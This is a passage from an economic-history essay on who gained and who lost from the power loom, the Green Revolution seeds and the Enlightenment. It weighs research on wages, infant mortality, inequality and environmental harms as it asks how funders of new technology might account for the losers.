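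The power loom can't explain all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Pay fell by almost 60% between 1806 and 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms. Even if each did the work of three weavers, they would have replaced 42,000 people in a trade of 240,000. The other cause was probably crowding. Machine-spun yarn had created a boom in weaving, anyone could learn the trade quickly, and the number of weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. The power loom then stopped pay from recovering. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and by 1833 Britain had about 100,000 power looms.

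The spinning machines had therefore drawn tens of thousands of people into a trade that another machine was about to destroy. An investor who counts only the jobs a technology creates will miss this kind of harm.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labor". John Barton had failed to persuade him with a similar argument in 1817, so Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed his mind, probably the weavers' distress, which Ricardo could hardly miss as a member of Parliament on a poor relief committee. Their explanation is plausible, though they admit that nobody has found the moment when he changed his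 mind. The historian Joel Mokyr reads the chapter differently and thinks Ricardo still expected higher productivity to raise the demand for labour in the long run.

Acemoglu and Johnson also draw on E. P. Thompson, whose *The Making of the English Working Class* describes how weaving families worked together at home, ate when they chose and talked or sang as they worked. Factory owners set the hours, watched the workers closely and preferred to hire women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Thompson thought weavers resisted the factories until poverty forced them in. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of other work. Lancashire had no other booming industry, and cotton factories didn't expand fast enough to take many weavers until the 1820s.

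Both explanations weaken Michael Huemer's argument that displaced workers will find something else to do. If Thompson is right, the weavers gave up better wages to avoid the factory, so wage figures understate what factory workers had lost. If the jobs did not exist, Huemer's argument was wrong for a generation in the places that had the machines. His argument holds up better nationally, since Britain had no mass unemployment. Crafts also points out that lower-middle-class families rose from 9% of all families in 1798 to 15% in 1846 as new kinds of work appeared, although a weaver of fifty was unlikely to become a clerk.

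### The Luddites

Some workers attacked the machines. The Luddite movement began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 among stocking knitters, who broke the frames of masters they accused of cutting pay and selling shoddy goods. It spread to the men who finished woollen cloth in Yorkshire and to crowds in Lancashire who attacked power-loom mills. Carton describes the Luddites as home weavers who wrecked steam-powered looms and factories, which leaves out the knitters and the cloth finishers. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813.

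These workers were reacting to more than novelty. Crowds had also attacked spinning machines in 1779, but the attacks soon stopped because the growing weaving trade employed anyone the machines displaced. Rural workers rioted in 1830, when farmers were adopting threshing machines that took away labourers' winter earnings.

### Born in 1780, born in 1840

The table uses these averages to show real earnings over two working lives, with the average worker's real earnings in 1770 set to 100. The figures up to 1860 come from Crafts, who gives real earnings for each decade using Allen's prices. The figures from 1860 to 1900 extend that series at Allen's growth rate of 1.61% a year.

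| Age | Born in 1780 | Born in 1840 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 109 | 155 |
| 40 | 112 | 213 |
| 60 | 127 | 293 |

The average wage rose by 16% during the first worker's forty years and by 89% during the second's. Most of the 16% rise came after the first worker turned fifty. When the first worker was sixty, the average wage still bought less than it would when the second worker was twenty. If Clark's prices are used, the improvement starts earlier, when the first worker was about 35.

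A handloom weaver born in 1780 did far worse, earning 240d a week at 26, 99d at 40 and 75d at 50. A grandchild born in 1840 would have entered an economy where wages were rising faster than ever before, but the weaver had probably died by then. The grandchild's gains will reassure anyone who thinks gains to descendants can make up for losses to their ancestors.

Economists disagree about why workers eventually benefited. Allen credits the accumulation of capital. Acemoglu and Johnson credit new tasks, such as work on the railways and in design and repair, and the votes and trade unions that let workers bargain for a share of the gains. These accounts are compatible, since workers need both something to bargain over and the power to bargain. But only the second would have helped a reformer in 1820 decide what to do, and the case for attaching conditions to funding depends on it.

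### Britain without the machines

All these comparisons are with the past, but a fairer one would be with what would have happened to the same people without industrialisation. That is hard to estimate, mainly because the population was growing so fast. At the end of the Napoleonic Wars, England's population was growing by about 1.5% a year, several times faster than before 1760. People were marrying earlier and fewer were dying of epidemics. In an economy that depends heavily on land, more people usually means lower wages.

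Crafts and Mills modelled English wages, births and deaths from 1570 to 1850. They estimate that before 1760 the population could grow by 0.4% a year without pushing wages down, and that afterwards it could grow by 1.5%. They then simulated the years after 1760 with the old 0.4% limit, and real earnings fell to 12% of their 1780 level by 1840. When they also removed the unusual changes in births and deaths, earnings fell only to 57%. Crafts and Mills don't regard these results as realistic, because people would have emigrated, married later or starved long before wages fell so far. Hans-Joachim Voth had earlier guessed that income per person would have fallen by only 8% to 18%.

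They also modelled the opposite case, with the Industrial Revolution but without the surge in population. Real earnings in 1840 would then have been 93% higher than they actually were. That figure is very uncertain, because it depends on an estimate of how much extra people depress wages, and the standard error of that estimate is twice its size. But Allen's quite different model also suggests that population growth held wages down. When he removed population growth from it, wages kept pace with output and the pause disappeared. Population growth can't be the whole explanation, however, since it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly.

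Between 1770 and 1840, the population of industrial Lancashire rose by about 370%, and farm labourers' real wages there rose by 23%. In rural Dorset, the population rose by only 80%, and real wages fell by 25%. These figures are rough, and the two counties differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a poor labourer was better off near the mills than far from them.

This is the best evidence from the Industrial Revolution in favour of funding the machines. It weakens if industrialisation caused the population surge, for example by giving young people wages that let them marry earlier. In that case the machines only relieved a pressure on wages that they had created. Crafts and Mills think industrialisation is unlikely to have raised the population by reducing deaths, and consider it unsettled whether it did so by increasing births. The age at marriage fell by similar amounts in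 very different parts of England, and poor relief that paid allowances for children may explain much of the rise in births.

But the counterfactual cannot justify everything that happened. It compares industrial Britain with a Britain that had no machines, and Parliament never faced that choice. Parliament could have let the power loom spread and still helped the handloom weavers, who petitioned it for decades. Raising the pay of all 240,000 weavers from 75d a week in 1830 to the roughly 120d that factory workers earned would have cost about £2.3 million a year. The £20 million that Parliament set aside for slave owners in 1833 would have covered that for more than eight years.

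Opponents of imposing the losses can reply that even this subsidy would have replaced only part of what a weaver earned in 1806, and that nobody asked the children in the mills and mines for their consent. The subsidy would also have had to be limited to existing weavers, because the trade was easy to enter and an open subsidy would have drawn in more people, as the spinning machines had done.

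## The Green Revolution: who gained, who lost and how soon

British mill owners invested for profit, but most funders of the Green Revolution never expected their money back. Comparing the two helps test whether greed explains why so little of the mills' early gain reached the weavers. From the mid-1960s, farmers in Asia and Latin America planted new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more grain than the old ones. Foundations and governments had paid for the research, and the scientists gave the seeds away. Critics still said that the seeds enriched landowners and ruined tenants and small farmers.

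### Foundations, governments and the Cold War

In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation started a farm research programme in Mexico, where the American plant scientist Norman Borlaug bred wheat. His team released a variety that resisted a fungal disease in 1948, and in the 1950s began breeding plants with shorter stalks. In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up a rice institute in the Philippines. Its breeders crossed a tall Indonesian rice with a short one from Taiwan in 1962 to produce IR8, which newspapers called "miracle rice".

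India had good reason to be interested, because the Bengal famine of 1943 had killed between two and four million people and the country still relied on imported grain. The economist Sheetal Sekhri says in the American Economic Association's *Agricultural productivity and chronic disease* (2024) that the Indian government invited Borlaug in 1963 and that farmers received the first seeds in 1966.

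*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) describes the funders' motives as a mixture of humanitarian aims and Cold War strategy, since American officials feared that hungry peasants would support communist revolutions. William Gaud, who ran the American government's aid agency, popularised the name "Green Revolution" in 1968 by contrasting it with the Soviet red one.

Still, nobody was trying to make money from the seeds, and this affected who could get them. Farmers can save and replant wheat and rice, and many got the new varieties from a neighbour, so a company could have kept hardly any of the value.

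The funders' choices also left out many African farmers. Breeders started with wheat, rice and maize, partly because scientists in rich countries had worked on these crops for decades. Better varieties of millet, sorghum and cassava, which those farmers depended on, did not appear until the 1980s.

### Water, fertiliser and who could start first

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall and tend to topple under the weight of their grain when heavily fertilised. Short plants stay upright and put more of their energy into grain. Brainerd and Menon (2014), in *Seasonal effects of water quality*, say the new seeds can yield two to four times as much as local ones, but need more fertiliser and water. They also need the water at the right time. Sekhri found that the seeds spread fastest in districts with plentiful groundwater, where farmers could irrigate when they needed to instead of waiting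 for rain.

Shah (2021), in *Water and Agricultural Transformation*, calls the Green Revolution "a package deal". India's fertiliser use rose from two million tonnes in 1970–71 to more than 27 million in 2018–19. Its irrigated area more than doubled, and farmers came to rely heavily on deep tube wells. The seed was cheap, but farmers had to buy fertiliser months before the harvest, and a well cost much more. Large landowners had savings or could borrow from a bank, while tenants could often borrow only from the village moneylender.

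Farmers who could not afford the package could lose income even if their harvests stayed the same. Suppose a farmer harvests two tonnes of grain and sells them for £100 each. A neighbour with a well spends an extra £60 on the package and doubles his harvest to four tonnes. When enough people do this, the price falls to £80 a tonne. After the extra spending, the neighbour's income rises from £200 to £260, while the first farmer's falls from £200 to £160. Handloom weavers lost income in much the same way when machines made cloth cheaper.

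But many poor farmers eat most of what they grow. A farmer who sells only half a tonne loses £10, while a landless labourer who buys a tonne of grain a year saves £20. Cheap grain therefore helps many of the poorest people directly, much more than cheap cloth did.

### What a ten-year delay would have cost

Gollin and colleagues estimated the gains using the new varieties' release dates, which depended on progress in the laboratory and the test field, not on any one country's economic prospects. Within each country, they compared crops that had new varieties with crops that did not. The two groups had followed the same trend before the release dates. Ten years after a release, yields of the improved crop were 9% higher than they would otherwise have been, and after forty years they were 75% higher.

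They then compared 90 developing countries by the crops each had grown before 1965, because countries that already grew a lot of wheat or rice benefited earlier and more. About ten years after the first releases, incomes in those countries began to grow faster than elsewhere. Gollin and colleagues calculated that if the process had started ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17%, or $1,273, lower in 2010. In today's poorest countries, it would have been $392 lower. The total loss by 2010 would have been about $83 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The developing world would also have had 223 million more people, because better-off families had fewer children.

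These figures are uncertain. Rice-growing countries such as South Korea also industrialised quickly for other reasons, and although Gollin and colleagues allow for earlier growth, they may not have fully separated the effect of the seeds from that of industrialisation. Jacob Moscona, who used a similar method, found no evidence that the seeds raised national income. The $83 trillion also leaves out environmental damage and health benefits. But the research cost so little that it would have been an excellent investment even if the true gain were a tenth of the estimate.

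### Fewer infant deaths

The strongest evidence in the funders' favour concerns children. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020) uses surveys in which mothers in 37 developing countries listed their children's births and deaths. The sample covers about 600,000 rural children born between 1961 and 2000. Nobody recorded how many farmers in each village used the new seeds, so the researchers estimated it from maps of local crops and national figures on the use of new seeds for each crop. They then compared places within each country to see whether infant deaths fell faster where the seeds spread faster.

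The seeds lowered infant mortality by an estimated 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Infant mortality in the sample fell from 18% in the early 1960s to 8% in the late 1990s, so the seeds would account for about a quarter to a half of the improvement. Poorer households benefited more, and the effect was about three times as large in South Asia as in Africa. Overall, boys gained more than girls, and girls gained clearly only in countries where their schooling was closer to boys'. This suggests that some families gave the extra food or money to their sons first. Economists who compared Indian districts found a similar overall effect on infant mortality.

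According to UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*, the seeds were preventing 3 to 6 million infant deaths a year by 2000. This estimate may be too high, because it seems to apply a result for rural families to all births in developing countries, but it gives a rough idea of the harm a delay would have done. If everything had happened one year later, the total number of infant deaths prevented by 2000 would have been lower by that last year's 3 to 6 million. The case against delay is therefore far stronger for these seeds than for the loom.

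This evidence leaves out families that lost their land and left for a city, the families early critics worried about most. The researchers included only mothers who had never moved, because they had to know which seeds were in use around each child.

### What the early critics saw

The American political scientist Francine Frankel visited five Indian districts in 1969 for her book *India's Green Revolution* (1971). In Ludhiana, a wheat district in Punjab, she found that most farmers had gained something, but those with more land had gained much more. In the rice districts, where many farmers had tiny plots or rented their land, she thought most had fallen behind. Some tenants were worse off in absolute terms because landlords, seeing more profit in the land, raised the rent or took the land back to farm themselves.

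Frankel expected this to end in political conflict. In Thanjavur, one of the districts she studied, labourers had asked for higher wages, and in December 1968 a landlord's men burned more than forty people from labouring families to death in a hut. The new seeds had raised the value of what the two sides were fighting over, but they can't explain the dispute alone. It also had older causes, including caste and a long struggle between landowners and communist unions.

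Keith Griffin, a development economist, put more blame on governments in *The Political Economy of Agrarian Change* (1974). He argued that large landowners got cheap loans, subsidised fertiliser and the best access to water, while peasants paid far more for credit if they could get it at all. A government that left those advantages in place and then brought in seeds that depended on them would widen the gap. Griffin's argument is more a criticism of how governments introduced the seeds than of the seeds themselves, and it fits the view that funders should attach conditions.

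*Growth and Entitlements* (Osmani, 1993) sorts the critics' claims into several kinds of loss. Small farmers might adopt the new technology too late, sell their land to richer neighbours, or lose their tenancies, and wage labourers might lose work to tractors. Even someone who keeps a farm or a job may not get enough to eat. Weltagrarbericht's *East and South Asia and the Pacific (ESAP) Report* notes that hunger persisted in South Asia even as food per person increased, because people had unequal access to food and to the means of producing it.

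Most researchers at first agreed that inequality had grown. *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?* (Freebairn, 1995) reviewed more than 300 studies from 1970 to 1989, and about 80% of those that reached a conclusion on the point found that the new technology had increased inequality. Western authors and people who wrote general essays about several countries were more likely to find growing inequality than Asian authors who did case studies in India or the Philippines. Counting studies is a poor way to settle the matter if many of the essays rely on the same few early reports.

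Growing inequality also doesn't prove that poor people lost. If a landowner's income rises by half and a labourer's by a tenth, the gap widens but both are better off. People who care about inequality may still object, but their complaint is weaker than that of a tenant who has lost a farm.

### The same villages ten years later

Hazell and Ramasamy, in *The Green Revolution reconsidered*, studied villages in North Arcot, a rice-growing district in southern India. An earlier survey had found that few small farmers there were using the new seeds. About a decade later nearly all of them were, and small farmers and landless labourers had gained proportionally as much as large farmers.

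This is good evidence that the lag in the early surveys was temporary. It does not show that the gains were equal in money, since the same percentage gain is worth much more on a large farm. North Arcot also had many irrigation wells, so its experience is weak evidence about villages that depended on rain. And a 1983 survey of a village's residents would not include a tenant who left in 1969.

National figures show a similar pattern. According to Hazell (2003), between 50% and 65% of India's rural population was poor before the mid-1960s, with no clear trend, and the share then fell steadily to about a third by 1993. He attributes much of the fall to growth in farming and cheaper food. Hayami and Ruttan (1984) argued in *The Green Revolution* that critics should also have considered what would have happened without more productive seeds. With the population growing and land scarce, they argued,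 labourers would have become poorer. Crafts and Mills made a similar argument about British workers and the Industrial Revolution. The argument is more persuasive for the Green Revolution, because the new seeds slowed population growth, while industrialisation may have speeded it up.

The pattern later changed again. Basis Point Insight's *Did the Green Revolution Help Some Farmers More Than Others?* reports that smaller Indian farms earned more per acre than larger ones in 1971 and 1982. By 1999 the largest farms had caught up, and farms of about two hectares did worst. Depending on the year, a researcher could have concluded that the seeds were bad for small farmers, good for them, or bad for mid-sized ones.

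### Vandana Shiva's objection

Vandana Shiva, an Indian environmental activist, would reject most of this argument because it accepts that the seeds produced more. In *The Violence of the Green Revolution* (1991), she argues that scientists made the new varieties look better by counting only the grain from a single crop. Traditional farms in Punjab also grew pulses and oilseeds among the wheat, and their tall wheat plants provided straw for cattle, whose dung fertilized the soil. By her accounting, a farm that doubles its wheat harvest but loses these other products may gain little. She calls the seeds "high-responsive" because they yield more only if the farmer supplies the water and chemicals.

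She also thinks the seeds took control away from farmers, who had saved their own seed and kept their own soil fertile but came to depend on factories, banks and officials. Shiva says that Indian scientists were already working on ways to improve local varieties, and that foreign experts and funders pushed this work aside. She traces the violence in Punjab in the 1980s partly to farmers' anger over debt, river water and the prices Delhi set for their grain, though most observers described it as a conflict between Sikh militants and the Indian state.

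Shiva's point about accounting is good, and later evidence partly supports it. Singh, in *From Blessing to Burden*, found that Indian districts better suited to the new wheat and rice went on to grow fewer kinds of crop, with less lentil and millet and less protein available. But her conclusion that the whole project failed is hard to reconcile with the fall in infant deaths, which doesn't depend on how anyone counts the harvest. After the new seeds came in, cereal production tripled on only 30% more land, according to *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health*. The lost pulses and straw would have to be worth a great deal to offset that gain. Her political claim is the weakest, since farmers in neighbouring Haryana took up the same seeds without an insurgency.

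### Harms that came later

Some of the worst harms hardly existed when Frankel and Griffin were writing. Fertiliser runs off fields into rivers and wells, and Brainerd and Menon tested whether this runoff harmed babies. They used records from water-monitoring stations in India to count how many of seven fertiliser components exceeded American drinking-water limits in the month a child was conceived. States plant rice and wheat at different times, so children conceived in the same month in different states had different exposure.

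A 10% increase in this measure raised infant mortality by 4.64%, from about 74 deaths per thousand births to about 77. The measure rose by 56% between 1992 and 2005. The children of poor, uneducated women in the countryside suffered most. This result calls for some caution because Brainerd and Menon could match children to water data only by state, and a simpler comparison that ignores planting seasons gives a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

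Chemicals in the water do not overturn the finding of von der Goltz and colleagues, because their estimate is of the seeds' net effect on infant deaths. It already accounts for babies who died from pollution in the places that used the seeds. It may miss deaths downstream, where families got the chemicals without the better harvest.

Groundwater levels have also fallen. In 2009, Matthew Rodell and colleagues estimated from satellite data that Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan had lost 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2008. As the water table falls, farmers must drill deeper, and those who can't afford to lose their irrigation. Wells can also bring up arsenic. In *Arsenic and Water*, Jha found that household access to groundwater predicts exposure to arsenic in India better than fertiliser use or rice growing does, especially on the Ganges plain.

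Chronic disease may be the slowest harm to appear. In *The Curse of Plenty*, Sekhri and Shastry (2024) compared Indian men born before and after 1966 in districts with more and less groundwater. Men born from 1966 onwards in the water-rich districts were about 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to say that a doctor had diagnosed them with diabetes. By 1999–2000 they were also eating about 77 more calories a day, mostly from carbohydrates. Shastry's explanation, reported in Wellesley College's *Nutrition Shock*, is that children who grow up on plentiful rice and wheat keep the habit as adults.

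Sekhri and Shastry found no increase in cancer, asthma or tuberculosis, which should also have risen if richer districts simply had more doctors to make the diagnosis. However, they found no effect among women, and none they could distinguish from chance when interviewers returned to the same households a few years later, so the evidence is only suggestive. Singh also found that people exposed to the Green Revolution as small children grew up shorter. Some of them might otherwise have died as babies, in which case the difference in height is partly a result of the seeds saving lives.

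### Early harm and later gain?

The table sets the gains and harms side by side, in rough order of when they appeared.

| Years after 1966 | Gains | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | New seeds go from 4% to 30% of India's wheat land in two years | Landlords evict tenants; wage disputes |
| About 10 | Incomes grow faster in countries that grow wheat and rice; India exports more grain than it imports | Farmers without irrigation face lower prices |
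| 20–30 | Rural poverty in India falls to about a third | More farm chemicals in water |
| About 40 | Yields of improved crops are 75% higher | Groundwater falls; men born after 1966 may have more diabetes |

The evicted tenants, and perhaps the small farmers of North Arcot, were harmed early and gained later, but the Green Revolution as a whole did not follow that pattern. Many people ate better within a few harvests, whereas British workers waited decades for higher wages. Families that had more food in 1970 had already benefited, so justifying their losses did not depend on gains to their grandchildren.

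With groundwater, the benefits came first and the harm later. Discounting, which counted against the loom, therefore makes the technology look better here. A loss of £100 in forty years' time counts as £31 at a discount rate of 3% and about £7 at 7%, so an official in 1966 who foresaw the wells running dry might still have ignored the loss. Herzen's caryatids held up a floor for later people to dance on, but in Punjab the earlier generation enjoyed some of the benefits itself. It also left its children richer and more likely to survive.

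A funder also cannot agree to compensate people for harms that nobody has noticed yet. In 1966, hardly anyone could have predicted diabetes in men who were not yet born. But people could foresee that landlords would evict tenants, and a government could have given tenants secure leases and small farmers cheap credit while the seeds were spreading. Far too many people would have died if it had waited ten years to arrange this first.

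When a technology's harms come after its gains, the gains can help pay to deal with them. India could have set aside part of its early gains to line canals, test wells and help farmers grow crops that need less water, without borrowing as the government in the loom example had to. In 1997 Punjab's government instead gave farmers free electricity for their pumps, so pumping for another hour added nothing to their bills but left their neighbours' wells a little drier.

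## The Enlightenment: a disruption of ideas

Some technology investors also compare their work with the Enlightenment, the movement of the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries whose writers wanted reason and evidence to count for more than tradition and religious authority. In *How technological progress leads to economic growth* (2025), a16z crypto, a branch of Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, interviews the economic historian Joel Mokyr. The interviewer compares the scholars who once exchanged letters across Europe with the early bloggers, and Mokyr likes the analogy. But he says that nobody designed or founded the scholars' network, known as the "Republic of Letters", and that it succeeded in spite of governments more than because of them. He also doubts that we can learn much about the present from history, because the present is so different.

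People paid for the academies, writers and books of the Enlightenment, though they could not buy a stake in it as they could in a cotton mill. Their choices had consequences they could not have foreseen.

### What people paid for

The French crown paid members of the Academy of Sciences in Paris, while the fellows of the Royal Society in London paid for their own meetings. Writers lived partly on money from patrons. The now little-known playwright B. J. Saurin received 8,600 livres a year in pensions and gifts, when a skilled worker made about 15 livres in a good week. Denis Diderot averaged 2,600 livres a year for editing the *Encyclopédie*, a 28-volume work that tried to gather all human knowledge and slipped in much criticism of church and state.

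The *Encyclopédie* was also a very good investment. The historian Robert Darnton (1973) reconstructed its finances in *The Encyclopedie Wars of Prerevolutionary France*, mostly from the papers of a Swiss publisher. The first edition, published from 1751 to 1772, probably made a gross profit of about 2.5 million livres, although the government suppressed the first two volumes and later withdrew the publishers' licence. Each set cost 980 livres, and at least half of them went abroad.

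In 1768 the Paris publisher Charles-Joseph Panckoucke bought the rights to future editions of the *Encyclopédie*. When Joseph Duplain, a Lyons bookseller, began taking orders for a cheaper pirate edition at 384 livres, Panckoucke decided to join him. Printing was so expensive that they raised money from groups of French and Swiss bankers, and people in Lyons invested small sums too. They printed about 8,000 sets. The Swiss publisher, which owned a share, estimated that the edition cost 1.1 million livres and brought in 2.5 million, a return of about 120%. Duplain hid nearly a thousand sales from his partners and had to pay them 200,000 livres when they caught him. He still had enough to buy a country estate and an office that made him a nobleman.

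By the late 1770s the government was on the publishers' side. It had once locked up 6,000 volumes of a reprint in the Bastille, but now it seized smuggled crates of a rival edition, acting on information from Panckoucke. The rivals, whose edition sold for only 231 livres, eventually paid him 24,000 livres for access to the French market.

Darnton suspects that the publishers were too busy calculating profits to think much about enlightening anyone. A 1980 review of his later book on the subject, in The New York Review of Books, concluded that their greed had served humanity anyway. This is partly right, since competition brought the price down. But even at 384 livres, a set cost a locksmith or carpenter about 26 weeks' wages, so the cheaper editions reached lawyers, officials and country gentlemen but hardly anyone poorer.

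### Useful knowledge

The strongest claim for the Enlightenment's long-run benefits is that it made economic growth last. Mokyr (2017) argues in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* that earlier growth came mostly from trade and better markets. That kind of growth slows as people use up the opportunities, and a war or a greedy ruler can undo it. Craftsmen also invented many useful things, but they seldom knew why their techniques worked, which limited how far they could improve them.

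Enlightenment thinkers wanted people who studied nature to talk to people who made things. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, for example, depended on the discovery in the previous century that air has pressure and that a vacuum is possible. Mokyr argues that growth became much harder to reverse once technology rested on this kind of knowledge. The Thirty Years' War set Germany back for a long time in the seventeenth century, but the disasters after 1914 did not do comparable damage to the world's long-run growth rate.

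In a lecture, *Economic Progress and its Discontents* (2023), Mokyr says that material life improved for the great majority of working people especially after 1850, which fits the record of British wages. The main gains for ordinary families therefore came about a century after the first volume of the *Encyclopédie*.

Many historians doubt that science mattered much to industry before the twentieth century. Mokyr accepts that some leading inventors had little formal training, and he quotes Donald Cardwell's remark that nothing in the period's textile machines would have puzzled Archimedes. So the power loom, which badly harmed the weavers, was among the inventions that owed least to Enlightenment science. Mokyr replies that science and craft worked together, as they did in water power, gas lighting and chemical bleaching, and that dividing the credit between them overlooks this. He is probably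 right about those industries, but his argument makes it hard to say how much later growth would have happened without the Enlightenment.

### Subscribers and growing towns

Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, tested part of Mokyr's argument with Duplain's secret list of orders, which shows how many sets went to each French town. They used the number of sets divided by the town's 1750 population as a measure of how many people there had advanced knowledge or an interest in it. They had population figures for 193 towns, 85 of which had subscribers.

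Between 1750 and 1850, towns with subscribers typically grew by about 67% and towns without them by about 30%. Bigger towns were more likely to have a subscriber, but the gap was almost as large between towns of similar size. Between 1700 and 1750, before French industry took off, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Neither literacy nor sales of the Swiss publisher's other books predicted which towns would grow.

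Growing towns are not always good places to live, as Manchester showed. But in areas with more subscribers, army recruits in the 1820s were also slightly taller, and firms in the more inventive industries were more productive in the 1840s.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer think the *Encyclopédie* sold best where there were already many educated people, and they don't claim that it caused any of this. Towns that had a scientific society before 1750 had almost four times as many subscribers per head as other towns. A patron who sent a hundred free sets to a town with few educated people would therefore have had little reason to expect factories to follow.

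It is also unclear how many subscribers had anything to do with industry, because the names of individual buyers survive for only a few places. In Besançon, only 14 of the 137 known buyers were merchants or manufacturers, and according to The New York Review of Books, the old administrative towns bought far more sets than ports such as Nantes. Squicciarini and Voigtländer reply that many nobles and officials invested in industry or promoted it. They also find that towns with many noble families did not grow faster unless they had many subscribers too, which suggests that money alone was not the explanation.

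### The Revolution and its wars

The case against the Enlightenment rests mostly on the French Revolution. During the Terror of 1793–94, revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death, and many more died in prison or without a trial. Civil war in the Vendée, in western France, killed well over 100,000. France's wars with most of Europe between 1792 and 1815 killed several million. They also slowed French economic growth until 1815, largely because a British blockade cut France off from trade and new techniques. This left France about a generation behind Britain.

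Edmund Burke blamed men of letters for the French Revolution in 1790. In 1856, Alexis de Tocqueville argued more carefully that the monarchy had kept almost everyone out of public affairs, so writers with no experience of governing came to lead public opinion. Among recent historians, Jonathan Israel thinks radical philosophy was the main cause. Others point first to the crown's debts, the bad harvest of 1788 and the price of bread. Roger Chartier has suggested that the revolutionaries partly invented the Enlightenment by choosing certain dead authors as their forerunners.

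Darnton's evidence partly supports both sides. He estimates that France had between 14,000 and 16,000 sets of the *Encyclopédie* before 1789, and the provincial lawyers, officials and landowners who bought them belonged to the class that led the Revolution. But he says that nobody can know what message the readers took from it. Panckoucke heard that some subscribers in Lyons could not read. A priest edited the cheaper edition and added pious passages of his own. Royal ministers protected it, so they probably did not expect it to bring down the king.

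Enlightenment ideas probably explain what the revolutionaries tried to do better than they explain why the monarchy collapsed when it did. A bankrupt government would have had a crisis without them, but that crisis need not have led to a Declaration of the Rights of Man. The wars also had mixed causes. French leaders wanted to defend themselves against Austria and Prussia and to spread their principles, and Napoleon wanted an empire.

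### Reform by invasion

The French abolished guilds and serfdom in the parts of Germany they ruled, and introduced a legal code that treated everyone as equal before the law. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, 2011) examines whether these places later prospered more than the rest of Germany, measuring prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. The table gives the paper's averages for 13 territories west of the river Elbe.

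| Year | Under French rule for a time | Never under French rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.4 points |
| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 3.3 points |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.6 points |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 8.0 points |

Acemoglu and Cantoni found no benefit by 1850 after allowing for lasting differences between the territories. They estimate that 19 years of French rule had raised the urban share of the population by about 12 percentage points by 1900. That estimate is statistically weak, although the evidence looks a little stronger when they consider all the dates after 1800 together. They explain the delay by arguing that the reforms made it easier to start new businesses, which mattered most once modern industry arrived. They accept that the French plundered the territories and that the invasion may well have made people poorer at first.

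Other economists doubt there was any benefit. Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argue that the study gets the dates of the reforms wrong and that, with the correct dates, it explains nothing. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, used more detailed figures for the counties of Prussia, the largest German state. Most French rule was in the west, which was already more advanced. In about 1800, manufacturing employed 9.7% of the population in western Prussia and 3.6% in the east. The two regions were equally urban because much of the west's industry was in villages. After allowing for older regional differences, Edwards found that French rule had no favourable effect.

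Acemoglu and Cantoni did allow for how far west each territory lay, and their estimate grew. But with only 13 territories, it is hard to separate the effect of French rule from that of everything else that distinguished the Rhineland, so Edwards's evidence deserves more weight.

Even if Acemoglu and Cantoni are right, a twenty-year-old Rhinelander whose farm French soldiers plundered in 1795 would have reached 75 in 1850 without seeing any gain. Some reforms also did not need an occupation. Baden adopted a version of the French code in 1810 without one, and Prussia ended the guilds' powers the same year, though after losing a war to France.

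### The printing press

The printing press is a closer match for the loom, because it was a machine that someone financed. In the early 1450s Johann Fust, a businessman in Mainz, lent Johannes Gutenberg 1,600 guilders, and in 1455 Fust sued him and took over much of the equipment. The scribes who copied books by hand were the obvious losers. A few generations later, printers spread Martin Luther's attacks on the Church across Germany within weeks. France had religious wars from 1562 to 1598, and the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands.

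The economist Jared Rubin found that towns with a printing press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant, so the press probably helped divide Europe. But it was neither sufficient nor necessary to cause a war. Bohemia had fought a long religious war in the 1420s, before Gutenberg printed anything. In the Thirty Years' War, Catholic France fought on the same side as Protestant Sweden because its rulers feared the Habsburgs more than they disliked Protestants.

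The economic gains came sooner than the worst of the harm. Jeremiah Dittmar, cited by Squicciarini and Voigtländer, found that European towns with early presses grew faster after 1500. Similarly, in Punjab's Green Revolution, harvests rose long before the wells ran low. Fust could have foreseen the trouble for scribes, but he died in 1466, half a century before Luther's protest.

### Losers nobody could name

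The weavers and investors in the loom example could have foreseen the weavers' losses, but nobody in 1777 could have identified the families who would die in the Vendée. The ex ante version of contractualism judges a choice by people's prospects beforehand. The loom could be defended on those grounds only because people knew both their chance of losing and the size of the loss. The publishers can't use that defence, because a subscriber to the *Encyclopédie* could not have estimated the chance of a revolution or the harm it would do. Ignorance that deep doesn't show that the gamble was fair, and it also rules out arranging compensation in advance.

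The publishers do have another defence, which is that the deaths also depended on other people's decisions. Weavers lose customers as soon as someone runs a power loom, but a book leads to deaths only if people choose to kill. Judges signed the death sentences and generals invaded Germany. This doesn't excuse a publisher who prints a call to massacre, but an encyclopedia with articles on stocking frames is very different from such a call.

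The gains are harder to compare as well, because some of them were rights. Revolutionary France made Jews full citizens in 1791 and abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, though Napoleon restored it in 1802. Economists can ask how much money would compensate a weaver, but it would be odd to ask whether freed slaves gained enough to compensate their owners. Some of the losers, such as slave owners and lords with power over serfs, lost unjust advantages that the weavers never had.

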